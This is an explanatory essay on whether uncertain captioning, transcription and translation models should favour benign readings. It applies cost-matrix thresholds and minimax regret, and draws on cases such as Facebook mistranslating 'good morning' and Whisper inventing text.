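# Unequal error costs and whether uncertain generative models should lean toward benign outputs

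## What it means for an uncertain model to lean toward the benign reading

People use generative models, which produce text, speech or images, to caption videos, translate posts and answer questions. The input often has two plausible readings, one harmless and one harmful. If wrongly choosing the harmful reading would do far more damage than wrongly choosing the harmless one, an uncertain model might do well to lean toward the harmless reading. Whether it should depends on how much damage each mistake would do and on how people use the output.

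In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer at a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English (Smith, 2017, *Israel police mistakenly arrest Palestinian man for writing ‘good morning’ on Facebook*). Israeli police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, and the bulldozer added to the suspicion because attackers had used such vehicles before (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*). The officers discovered the mistake while questioning him and released him within hours. An engineering manager at Facebook apologised to him and his family in a statement to Gizmodo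 (*Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*).

Nobody outside the company established what went wrong in the translator. Magid wrote that a single letter separates the colloquial greeting from "hurt them", while Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reported no apparent similarity between the phrases. Commenters on the linguistics blog post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (Language Log, 2017) worked from an image of the Facebook post, which used a colloquial short form meaning roughly "may He make them spend the morning well". Some thought the software had swapped a letter and read the word as a verb for slaughtering or hurting. Another commenter found a rare dictionary sense of the greeting's verb, "to attack by morning".

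The remedy depends on the cause of the error. If the greeting was a close second among the software's candidate translations, a rule that weighed the harm of a false threat could have ranked it first. If the software gave the greeting almost no probability, perhaps because the colloquial form was rare in its training texts, such a rule would not have helped, and only someone who read Arabic could have caught the error before the man was arrested.

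### How a model arrives at one output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of words. It does this one small unit, or token, at a time. Given an input x and the tokens already written, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole output y is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

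The input x is the foreign sentence in translation and the recording in transcription. Developers fit the probabilities to an enormous body of text, so high probability means "typical, not correct", as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts it. The paper points out that no term in the training objective refers to the world. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) describes a similar process in speech recognition, where a system identifies the sounds in the audio and predicts the most probable word sequence to match them. When the sounds conflict with the more predictable sentence, the system sometimes chooses the predictable sentence.

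Decoding turns these probabilities into one output. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) lists the common methods. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and beam search keeps several promising partial sequences at each step. Suppose a captioning model gives an unclear word in a farming video a 60% chance of being "corn" and a 40% chance of being "porn". Greedy decoding prints "corn" every time, while sampling prints "porn" in about four captions out of ten. Neither method accounts for how much worse one mistake would be than the other. But decoding can also adjust the probabilities before choosing, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains, and that adjustment could favor "corn".

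Any such preference relies on the 60 and the 40 being calibrated, which means that they match how often the thing stated is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, borrow the example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. They also reprint measurements of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that strengthens behaviour that scores well. A poorly calibrated model can put a threat at 40% when the true figure is 4%, and weighing the consequences of each error carefully will not correct that estimate.

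A system can also abstain from choosing, by leaving a gap, flagging doubt or asking a question. Ordinary transcription software does little of this. Harrington and colleagues ran an open-source recogniser on clear recordings of thirteen young British men and found 69 stretches that they themselves could not make out. The software wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap, so a reader could not tell that any of the 69 were unclear. The emergency-call system in *TRIDENT* (2025), meant for callers with Caribbean accents, is designed to flag unreliable transcripts so that the dispatcher knows to listen to the audio.

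Models guess partly because of reward, the numerical score that training uses to make some outputs more likely than others. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best policy under that scoring, since a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. Human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how reward models, the programs that score outputs during training, learn this preference. These pressures push a model toward giving some answer, but they do not by themselves favour the harmless one. A developer could choose a reward that does.

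### Reporting a source and responding to a person

Transcription, translation, summary and captioning are reporting tasks, so the output should be faithful to a source. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws on an earlier survey to separate faithfulness errors, which involve the supplied text or instructions, from factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world. If a speaker gets a date wrong, the transcript should contain the wrong date. Likewise, if the speaker makes a threat, the transcript should contain the threat, and replacing it with a gentler word is an error even if nobody is upset by it.

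In a response task, someone asks the model for help, and the model may be uncertain what that person wants even if the wording is perfectly clear. A tenant who has lost a key and a burglar can both ask how to open a certain lock in the same words. No recording exists that would settle which of them is typing, and asking the person may not settle it either, because a burglar can lie.

In both kinds of task, the benign reading is the harmless interpretation of the input and the harmful reading is the other. A false alarm occurs when a system adopts the harmful reading but the benign one was true, as Facebook's translator did with the greeting. A miss is the reverse. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) gives a clear example of a miss, from 2,200 Arabic tweets that a bilingual annotator compared with their machine translations. The translator consistently rendered the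 Gulf Arabic verb for "want" as "father". One affected tweet should have read "I don't have a good life, I want to commit suicide". Anyone using the translations to watch for people at risk could have overlooked it, especially because the mistranslations were fluent.

The same translator also made some text more alarming than the original, consistently translating another expression as "I want to die and kill you". About a third of the critical errors in the tweets involved dialect, which was also a suspected cause in the Facebook case. A blanket preference for milder wording might have removed the false threat, but it would not have recovered the lost plea and could have hidden other pleas that the translator got right.

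A benign bias is a tendency to give the benign reading more often than the evidence alone would support. People post greetings far more often than threats, so a calibrated translator will choose the greeting in most doubtful cases without being biased. It is biased when it gives the greeting even though the evidence favours the threat.

In a reporting task, a benign bias makes the output milder. In a response task, it makes the model more willing to help, because the benign reading of the question about the lock is that it comes from a locked-out tenant. Refusing the tenant is a false alarm, and instructing a burglar is a miss. The phrase "playing it safe" is misleading here because it means adopting the benign reading when writing a caption but the harmful reading when a chatbot refuses a request.

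### Which mistake costs more

An indistinct word in a recording might be "gum" or "gun", a pair that Harrington and colleagues use to illustrate a substitution that matters. In the captions of a children's cartoon, a wrong "gun" puts a weapon into a scene about sweets, while a wrong "gum" makes the viewer miss a small piece of the plot. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, found a false alarm of the first kind in children's videos, where "crab" was transcribed as "crap". Few parents would object if a caption system printed "gum" whenever it was genuinely uncertain.

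A system transcribing an emergency call might also be unsure whether the caller said "gun" or "gum". Sumter County in Florida handles about 80,000 emergency calls a year and uses an AI system to transcribe and summarise every incoming one, according to Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*. Dispatchers pass the information to crews in near real time, and the system can flag keywords such as "shooting". If the transcript wrongly says "gum", the crew has no reason to expect a weapon. If it wrongly says "gun", officers may arrive ready to confront someone who is unarmed, but a dispatcher who is still on the line can ask the caller to repeat the word. Missing a real gun is usually the worse mistake here, so a system built for cartoons, which favours "gum", would lean the wrong way.

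Emergency transcription is no longer a rare use. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded thought it should begin with routine tasks, including call transcription. A miss in these calls can be fatal. Up to a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognised during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, and the dispatcher then has no chance to talk the caller through chest compressions. That figure describes human dispatchers, so it does not show how many misses software would add. Some evidence about software comes from psychiatric settings, where *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports that speech recognition software failed to capture about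 one in five depression-related terms and had even higher error rates for speech about self-harm.

The harmful reading does not always contain a harmful word. Harrington and colleagues give the example of a person who says "I was at home" and a transcript that reads "I was not at home". A filter for offensive language would flag neither sentence, but in a police interview the added "not" could destroy an alibi. Which reading is harmful, and to whom, depends on how the transcript will be used.

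A human check that works makes false alarms less harmful. Israeli police could have shown the post to an Arabic speaker, and the false alarm would then have wasted only a minute of somebody's time. Misses are harder to catch this way, because a mild sentence gives the checker little reason to look twice. In the recordings that Harrington and colleagues studied, 26.5% of the substituted words changed the meaning yet made sense in context and resembled what the speaker had said. The three researchers, two of whom had written about these errors or accents before, overlooked several mistakes in their first rounds of correction. Misses are probably underrepresented in the public record for the same reason. The worker's arrest exposed the false alarm within hours and made news in several countries, but a threat that software translates as a greeting leads to no arrest and may never come to light.

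### The strong and the weak form of the question

The strong form of the question is whether a model should always prefer the benign reading when it is unsure, and the weak form is whether it should do so only when the error costs justify it. The weak form depends on the cost ratio, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which determines how probable the harmful reading must be before the model should adopt it.

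The strong form is appealingly simple because nobody has to quantify the harm of an arrest or an unanswered plea, which is hard to do. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise wrong answers, for instance by nine points when the model has been told to answer only if it is more than 90% sure. They write that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely real-world harm, but they call this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the group of users.

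The strong form leaves "unsure" undefined. A model that puts the threatening reading of a speaker's words at 99% is still, strictly, unsure. If any doubt triggers the benign reading, the model will remove nearly every real threat from its transcripts, which amounts to treating a false alarm as infinitely worse than a miss. If the rule applies only above some level of doubt, somebody has to pick that level, which sets a cost ratio whether they meant to or not. A fixed level might work well enough for cartoons, where false alarms are nearly always worse than misses, but it would work badly for the emergency call, where the weak form can mean leaning toward the harmful reading instead.

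So the weak form is the better question, but it is hard to answer because, as Kalai and colleagues pointed out, someone has to know the error costs. Staff at a dispatch centre have a fair idea of who will read their transcripts and what those readers will do next. Facebook's translator operated without that information. It supplied the same kind of translation to people browsing their friends' photographs and to officers looking for attackers, so a cost ratio chosen for the first group could be badly wrong for the second.

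## How unequal costs change the best choice

Suppose a captioning model has narrowed an unclear word down to two candidates, one benign and one harmful, and must print one of them. Let p be the probability that the harmful reading is true, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. For now, assume that a correct caption has zero cost.

If the model prints the harmful word, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p. The expected cost, meaning the average over many such cases, is therefore (1 − p) × C_FA. If it prints the benign word, it will be wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_M. The harmful word is the cheaper choice when

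(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M

Adding p × C_FA to both sides gives C_FA < p × (C_FA + C_M), and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

print the harmful reading only if p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. When both errors cost the same, it is 0.5 and the model prints the more likely word. Doubling both costs leaves the threshold unchanged, so only the cost ratio matters. A ratio of r gives a threshold of r / (r + 1), so the model should print the harmful reading only if it is more than r times as likely as the benign one.

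The rule appeared in medicine before it appeared in machine learning. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who derived it in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient who might be ill. American guidelines on preventing breast cancer use such a threshold, recommending annual surveillance for women whose predicted five-year risk is below 1.7% and preventive treatment for women whose risk is higher. The formula gives this threshold if failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 58 times as bad as treating one who will not. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of the 1.7% figure in the guideline's documentation.

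### The cost matrix

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the same threshold for machine learning. Elkan's starting point is a cost matrix, which has a row for each thing the system might predict and a column for each thing that might be true. For an unclear word in a farming video, with a false alarm nine times as costly as a miss, it looks like this:

| | Speaker said "corn" | Speaker said "porn" |
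|---|---|---|
| Caption prints "corn" | 0 | 1 (miss) |
| Caption prints "porn" | 9 (false alarm) | 0 |

The expected cost of a row is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the probability of its column. If the model gives "porn" a probability of 0.55, printing "porn" has an expected cost of 0.45 × 9 = 4.05, and printing "corn" has an expected cost of 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. The model should therefore print "corn", although it is the less likely word. Printing "porn" is the better choice only when its probability exceeds 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If clearer audio raises that probability to 0.95, the expected cost is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 for "porn" and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for "corn".

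Leaning toward the benign word makes the captions less accurate. Over 100 words like the first one, always printing "corn" produces 55 errors, and always printing "porn" produces 45. But the 55 misses cost 55 units in total, while the 45 false alarms cost 405.

The zeros in the matrix are a simplification, because some parents would dislike seeing "porn" in a caption even if the speaker had said it. If that correct caption has a cost of 0.5, a miss is only 0.5 worse than it, and the threshold rises to 9 / 9.5, or about 0.95. The threshold depends on how much worse each error is than the correct output in the same column.

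Elkan calls a cost matrix reasonable only if every error costs more than the corresponding correct prediction. If a correct "porn" cost 1 or more, "corn" would be at least as good whichever word the speaker said, and the model should never print "porn", however clearly the speaker said it. A video service could adopt that policy without contradicting itself, but it would be censoring a word it had recognized, and it couldn't justify that by uncertainty about the audio.

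### How far to lean, and which way

Suppose that in the emergency call where the caller said either "gun" or "gum", a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. If the model gives "gun" a probability of 0.05, printing "gun" costs 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 on average, and printing "gum" costs 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, so the transcript should read "gun" even though the caller probably said "gum".

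The rule therefore determines how far the model should lean, and the direction depends on the use. In the farming video, it changes the output to the benign word only when the probability of the harmful word is between 0.5 and 0.9. It favours the harmful word in the emergency call, but changes the output only when that word's probability is between 0.01 and 0.5. Outside those ranges, the model prints whichever word is likelier. The arithmetic does not support a general preference for benign output, and plenty of software has reason to lean the other way. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which covers message screening, treats letting a harmful message through as the critical failure and blocking an acceptable one as the lesser error.

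A very low threshold can also change the error costs used to set it. When the probability of "gun" is barely above 0.01, about 99 of every 100 transcripts that read "gun" will be wrong. Crews who learned this might stop preparing for a weapon when they saw the word. A correct "gun" would then help less, so a miss would no longer be 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

### When nobody can give a probability

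The calculation needs a value for p. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) describes two well-known rules for choosing without one. One is the worst-case rule, or minimax, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied. It compares the most that each option could cost and picks the option with the smaller maximum. In the farming video, "corn" can cost at most 1 and "porn" at most 9, so the rule picks "corn". In the emergency call, it picks "gun".

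Leonard Savage, another statistician, called this rule "ultrapessimistic" and suggested minimax regret instead. Regret is the extra cost of an option compared with the best option for the situation that turns out to be true. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If we know only that the speaker said one of two words, the best option is always the correct word, which has zero cost, so regret equals cost and the two rules agree. Both pick the output whose error has the lower cost, regardless of how likely it is to be wrong. In the farming video, they would put "corn" in every doubtful caption, which is the strong form of the question.

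The rules can disagree when people know something about p. Suppose tests on noisy recordings show that it lies between 0.85 and 0.97, and nobody can narrow it further. The expected cost of "porn" could be as high as 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and that of "corn" no higher than 0.97, so the worst-case rule picks "corn". For minimax regret, take each end of the range in turn:

- If p is 0.97, "corn" costs 0.97 and "porn" costs 0.27, so the regret of printing "corn" is 0.70.
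- If p is 0.85, "porn" costs 1.35 and "corn" costs 0.85, so the regret of printing "porn" is 0.50.

Minimax regret therefore picks "porn". Dominitz and Manski describe a shortcut for choosing between treating a patient and waiting, and it also works here. Regret grows in proportion to the distance between p and the threshold, so it is enough to compare the threshold with the midpoint of p's range. Here the midpoint is 0.91, just above the threshold of 0.9.

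Minimax regret suits a language model better than the worst-case rule does, because the model always gives a probability and the doubt is how far to trust it. Suppose a model gives "porn" a probability of 0.92, but past records show only that the true probability in such cases is between 0.80 and 0.96. The midpoint, 0.88, is below the threshold, so the caption should read "corn", even though 0.92 would have passed.

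The midpoint depends entirely on the two ends of the range, so one far-fetched extreme can determine the choice. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose multiplying each regret by a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously the decision-maker takes that possibility. Suppose p is either 0.85 or 0.97, and the higher figure gets half the weight of the lower. The regret of "corn" falls from 0.70 to 0.35, and "corn" becomes the choice. But when they apply the same weighting to the worst-case rule, taking a possibility more seriously can push the choice away from the option that would be best if that possibility were true. Where someone can defend actual probabilities, expected cost uses all of them, and I see little reason to use either substitute.

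### Counting the cost of the precaution

People often defend a benign bias as a precaution. A standard objection is that precautionary rules ignore the downsides of the precaution itself. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) makes this objection to strong versions of the principle in law, which require regulating an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. The article calls these versions "literally paralyzing" because, in the relevant cases, every step creates some risk, including doing nothing. Likewise, either "gum" or "gun" in the emergency transcript can put someone in danger, so "be cautious" does not settle which to print.

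A precautionary rule also ignores differences in probability. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, imagines two new pesticides, one with a 0.9 chance of causing cancer and the other with a 0.4 chance. A regulator who assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise must restrict both equally. Likewise, a captioning system that assumes the worst about false alarms treats 0.55 and 0.99 chances of "porn" alike.

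The objection succeeds against the strong form of the question, which in effect sets the cost of a miss, C_M, to zero and the threshold to 1. The threshold rule avoids the objection because it includes that cost. If a wrong "corn" hardly matters to anyone, the cost is small, so the threshold will be close to 1 anyway and a blanket precaution will do little damage.

A better argument for precaution, which Dominitz and Manski take from the economists Grant and Quiggin, concerns unforeseen consequences. Suppose the consequences of one option are well understood, while the other could bring mostly unpleasant surprises. A calculation that includes only the known risks will then underestimate the harm from the second option. The arrest over the Facebook greeting fits this description, since a developer weighing the harms of translation errors could easily have overlooked arrests.

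But the argument requires one option to carry less risk of unforeseen consequences than the other, and mistranslating a threat as a greeting can also have such consequences. Even when the risks differ, the conclusion is limited. In Dominitz and Manski's version based on expected welfare, the precaution is clearly justified if the smallest plausible loss from surprises, weighted by how seriously one takes them, exceeds the riskier option's advantage in the foreseen cases. For a caption, this would add a finite amount to C_FA, which raises the threshold but leaves it below 1.

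### What the rule assumes

The threshold rule assumes that the costs are known, the probabilities are trustworthy, there are only two options, and the output has one user.

The costs need not be exact. When "porn" has a probability of 0.55, "corn" is the better caption at any cost ratio above 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.2, so people who disagree about whether the ratio is 5 or 9 can still agree on the caption. At 0.85 the break-even ratio is about 5.7, so they would choose different captions. Testing several ratios is one way to handle such disagreement. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026), a study of whether to allocate donated kidneys through the standard sequence or outside it, evaluates its policies at seven ratios. In its main results, wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence costs half as much as wrongly keeping one in, so a kidney stays in only if the probability that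 it belongs there is at least two thirds.

Costs can also change from one case to the next. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance plus a lost profit of 2% of the price. If the bank approves a fraudulent purchase, it loses the full price and the $20 benefit of catching the fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $5,000 purchase once it passes about 2%. A captioning system with one cost ratio for every video ignores these differences.

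A developer who states the costs of errors in a prompt is relying on the model to apply them correctly. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether six small models could do this. In one case, a struggling student may drop out, unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out above 9.1%. When the models gave a probability and a decision without written reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated. When they reasoned step by step, three of the six contradicted themselves in only 5–8% of cases. When the researchers withheld one or both costs, the threshold could not be calculated, but most of the models failed to detect this when answering without written reasoning.

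In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four older models the records of 768 patients and varied the stated costs of missing diabetes and of raising a false alarm, using three phrasings with each model. The answers shifted the right way, and in the right order, as each cost grew in only two of the twelve combinations. Often, raising either cost pushed the answer in the same direction. Larger current models may do better, and Yamin and colleagues cite evaluations in which leading models were fairly coherent. Still, a division is easy to do outside the model. Elkan (2001) similarly recommended training the system normally and then calculating the best decision explicitly from its probabilities.

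Those probabilities only need to fall on the right side of the threshold. If the model gives "porn" a probability of 0.55 and the true probability is 0.85, "corn" is still the right caption. But if the model gives it 0.95 and the true probability is 0.10, the model will print "porn" at an expected cost of 8.1, when "corn" would have cost 0.1. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured the effect of poor calibration on software that either acts by itself or asks for a human review, where a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews. Such software should act only when it is at least 90% sure. With a calibrated model, that threshold cost 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to data. With a poorly calibrated model, it cost 0.99, about as much as reviewing everything.

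Elkan's matrix can include more than two options. A third candidate word adds a row and a column, while leaving a gap and asking the speaker each add only a row. The simple threshold no longer applies, but the system can still choose the row with the lowest expected cost.

The assumption of a single user is harder to relax. Dominitz and Manski point out that a correct probability separates prediction from choice, because one person can estimate it and others can each apply their own threshold. A printed caption leaves out the probability. If the probability of "porn" is 0.55, a parent for whom a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss wants the caption to read "corn". A moderator searching the same captions for adult content may have the opposite ratio, and so a threshold of 0.1, and want "porn". No single word can suit both, but a system that gave both words with their probabilities would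 let each apply their own threshold.

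## How often systems add harm, and whether their confidence shows it

The threshold rule can prevent harm only if the model tends to give harmful readings a lower probability when they are wrong than when they are right. Researchers have counted wrong harmful readings in captions, transcripts and translations, but few have checked the model's confidence in those errors.

### Taboo words in children's captions

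Ramesh and colleagues collected about 7,000 English-language videos from popular YouTube Kids channels and examined their automatic transcripts from YouTube's captions and Amazon Transcribe, a commercial service. They combined a public list of offensive terms with taboo words that children had used in a field study, then dropped any word that appeared at least five times in the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar films rated for all ages. Many of the remaining 1,301 words could still be innocent ("ho" might come from Santa Claus), so the researchers picked out 16 that were unambiguously inappropriate. Nearly one video in ten had at least one of the 16 in its YouTube captions or Amazon transcript.

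The number of these words depended heavily on the choice of software. The paper's counts by channel add up to 813 for Amazon and 57 for YouTube.

The researchers randomly drew 100 caption passages containing one of five highly inappropriate words, and two people independently listened to the audio. No speaker had said the word in any of the passages. This result is compatible with the word having really been said in up to about 3% of such passages. By the threshold rule, the captions should therefore have avoided these words even if omitting a word that was said were 30 times as bad as inserting one that was not.

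Amazon's software gives each word a confidence score. Many of the taboo words scored above 0.9, so a rule that printed harmful words only above that score would still have printed them.

The scores could still have been well calibrated overall. Suppose the software gives 100,000 words a confidence of 0.95 and gets 95,000 of them right, so its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. If 100 of the 100,000 are taboo words and all 100 are wrong, they make up only 2% of the errors. The threshold rule depends on calibration among the words where a harmful reading is possible, and an average over all words can hide a failure there.

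Ramesh and colleagues also tried to repair the captions. They collected 652 passages that contained a taboo word and in which the two services largely agreed on the surrounding words. They blanked out the taboo word, listed words with a similar spelling or sound, and had a language model choose the most likely one. Although they tested only errors that a single word could fix, the best combination restored the right word in only 25% of the Amazon passages and 28% of the YouTube ones. The right word was among the top five suggestions in about 40%, which could help a human editor.

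The language model sometimes ranked the taboo word first. Given a choice between "corn" and "porn" to fill the blank in "I love ___", a model called BERT chose "porn". Megatron, the most successful model in the repair test, ranked a taboo word first in 15% of the Amazon passages and 17% of the YouTube ones.

### What the training text leads a model to expect

Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the models learned this preference from text meant largely for adults. Such an expectation affects a transcript through a simple multiplication:

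odds of "porn" given the audio = odds of "porn" before the audio × how much better the sound fits "porn" than "corn"

Suppose the sound fits "corn" twice as well as "porn", but "porn" is three times as common after "I love" in the training text. The odds of "porn" over "corn" are 3 × ½ = 1.5, a probability of 0.6, so the software prints "porn". On a farming channel, "porn" might be a thousandth as common as "corn" in that position. The same sound then gives odds of 0.0005, or a probability of about 0.05%.

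The channel is part of the evidence, so printing "corn" in a farming video is not a bias toward benign outputs. A developer should correct the system's expectation of which word is likely before setting a cost ratio. Raising the ratio to compensate for a poor expectation might fix the errors in farming videos, but it would also suppress the offensive word in videos where people say it.

A speech recogniser can fail almost completely on recordings unlike those it was trained on. In *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets*, Mensah, Wiafe and colleagues (2025) tested seven recognisers for Akan, a language that most Ghanaians speak. One model, trained on short phrases about finance, had a word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) of about 10% on similar recordings. On three other collections, including Bible readings and descriptions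 of pictures, its rate was above 90%.

Some models' errors were also easier to spot than others'. Models built on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, tended to produce fluent mistakes, such as "Neburankan" for the biblical name "Nebukadnezar". Models built on Wav2Vec2, which relies less on learned language patterns, produced fragments such as "NebukaX". An editor can see that "NebukaX" needs correcting, but might well accept "Neburankan" as a name.

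### Sentences that nobody spoke

When audio contains little or no speech, a transcription model can produce text from its expectations alone. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for invented text in transcripts of 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the recordings through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, and flagged passages that differed between the two runs and made the transcript longer than the speech. Checking these by hand, they found invented phrases or sentences in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because the method could not detect inventions that were identical in both runs.

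Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful: 19% had violence, sexual innuendo or a stereotype, 13% had a made-up name, relationship or illness, and 8% had a false sign of authority, such as a presenter's sign-off or a website address. One speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, and the transcript included an invented claim that he had "killed a number of people". Across all transcripts, roughly one in 200 contained a harmful invention.

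Invented text appeared in the transcripts of 1.7% of recordings by speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for other speakers. The gap was slightly wider, 1.8% against 1.1%, when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and background. Pauses are a likely reason, since recordings with a larger share of silence were more likely to produce invented text. On average, 41% of a recording by a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others.

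The two-word threshold does not describe this error well, because the right output during a pause is nothing. A system that must choose between two sentences will be wrong either way, so it also needs the option to output nothing.

Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, and only 12 of the transcripts still contained invented text. They found no comparable inventions when they ran the same recordings through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those recordings because Whisper had failed on them, which favored the other systems in the comparison.

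A later study, *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia recognisers on recordings of company earnings calls. Annotators marked words that did not correspond to any sounds in the audio, and found some in every system's transcripts. Between 21% and 44% of clips had invented text, depending on the system, but the researchers had chosen clips on which the systems disagreed, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Most inventions were stock words such as "you", "okay" and "thank you". However, a language model used to grade severity judged that more than a quarter of the inventions seriously distorted the meaning, even for the systems with the mildest errors.

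Whisper's large-v3 version is still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested that version on audio without speech. It wrote words for 62% of 42 clips of room noise, 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. A Malay version of Whisper, whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training, wrote words for only 17%, 31% and 9%. But it also missed more real speech, recovering only 41% of the spoken test phrases, compared with 70% for the original.

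The trade-off can be avoided. Zolkepli retrained Whisper on silent clips and clips of a synthetic voice speaking the phrases Whisper tends to hallucinate. The best version produced words for only 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. On real recordings without a voice, it still produced words 48% of the time.

Rates on ordinary speech are far lower. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that six other recent recognisers, all built on language models, invented text for about 0.01% of English recordings and for 0.3% to 1.8% of recordings in which speakers switched languages. Such rates depend on what counts as an invention. *NIM4-ASR* (2026), which reports a rate of 0.002% on Mandarin tests, counts a transcript only if it is more than 50% longer than the correct one and shares almost no words with it. The umbrella transcript would probably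 not qualify, because it began with the speaker's real words.

Published rates for invented text range from 0.002% to 97%, depending on the audio, the system and the definition, so a developer who needs a rate for emergency calls would have to measure it on such calls.

Detecting invented text afterwards is also difficult. Barański and colleagues scored each transcript by how predictable its wording was to a separate language model, but this worked poorly because the invented text was often short and fluent. Their best detector for Whisper large-v3 used the recogniser's internal activations, the numbers it computes while transcribing. It caught 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, and 54% of its flags were correct.

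### Offensive words in translation

Translation researchers use "added toxicity" to mean offensive words in a translation that have no counterpart in the source. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) measured it in NLLB, a translation model from Meta, in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*. They translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages and searched the translations for words on lists of offensive terms. The sentences combined templates with nearly 600 descriptions of people, as in "I am a disabled parent", and none of the English sentences contained a listed word.

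The share of translations with added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% across languages and was below 1% in all but 13. The upper limit is partly artificial because the researchers had excluded languages with rates above 5%, believing their word lists were faulty. The rate was 3.0% for descriptions that used nonsense words and 1.5% for those about sexual orientation. In one Catalan translation, "gangly" in "I'm a gangly child" became a vulgar insult.

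Native speakers then checked the flagged translations in several languages. Nearly all of those in Catalan, French, Spanish and Basque were offensive, but 36% of those in Western Persian and 59% of those in simplified Chinese were innocent uses of an ambiguous word. The study counted offensive words that the translator added but not those it removed, so it measured the translator's false alarms and not its misses.

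Costa-jussà and colleagues also looked for warning signs inside the translator by measuring how much each output word depended on the source sentence and whether the translation of a description stayed the same when the noun beside it changed. When the dependence was weak and the translation unstable, toxicity was twice as common as usual but still rare, at 0.6% of translations instead of 0.3%. Flagging all such cases would have sent 11% of the translations to a reviewer and caught only 22% of the toxic ones. The researchers offered these signs as an explanation of toxicity and did not recommend them for detection.

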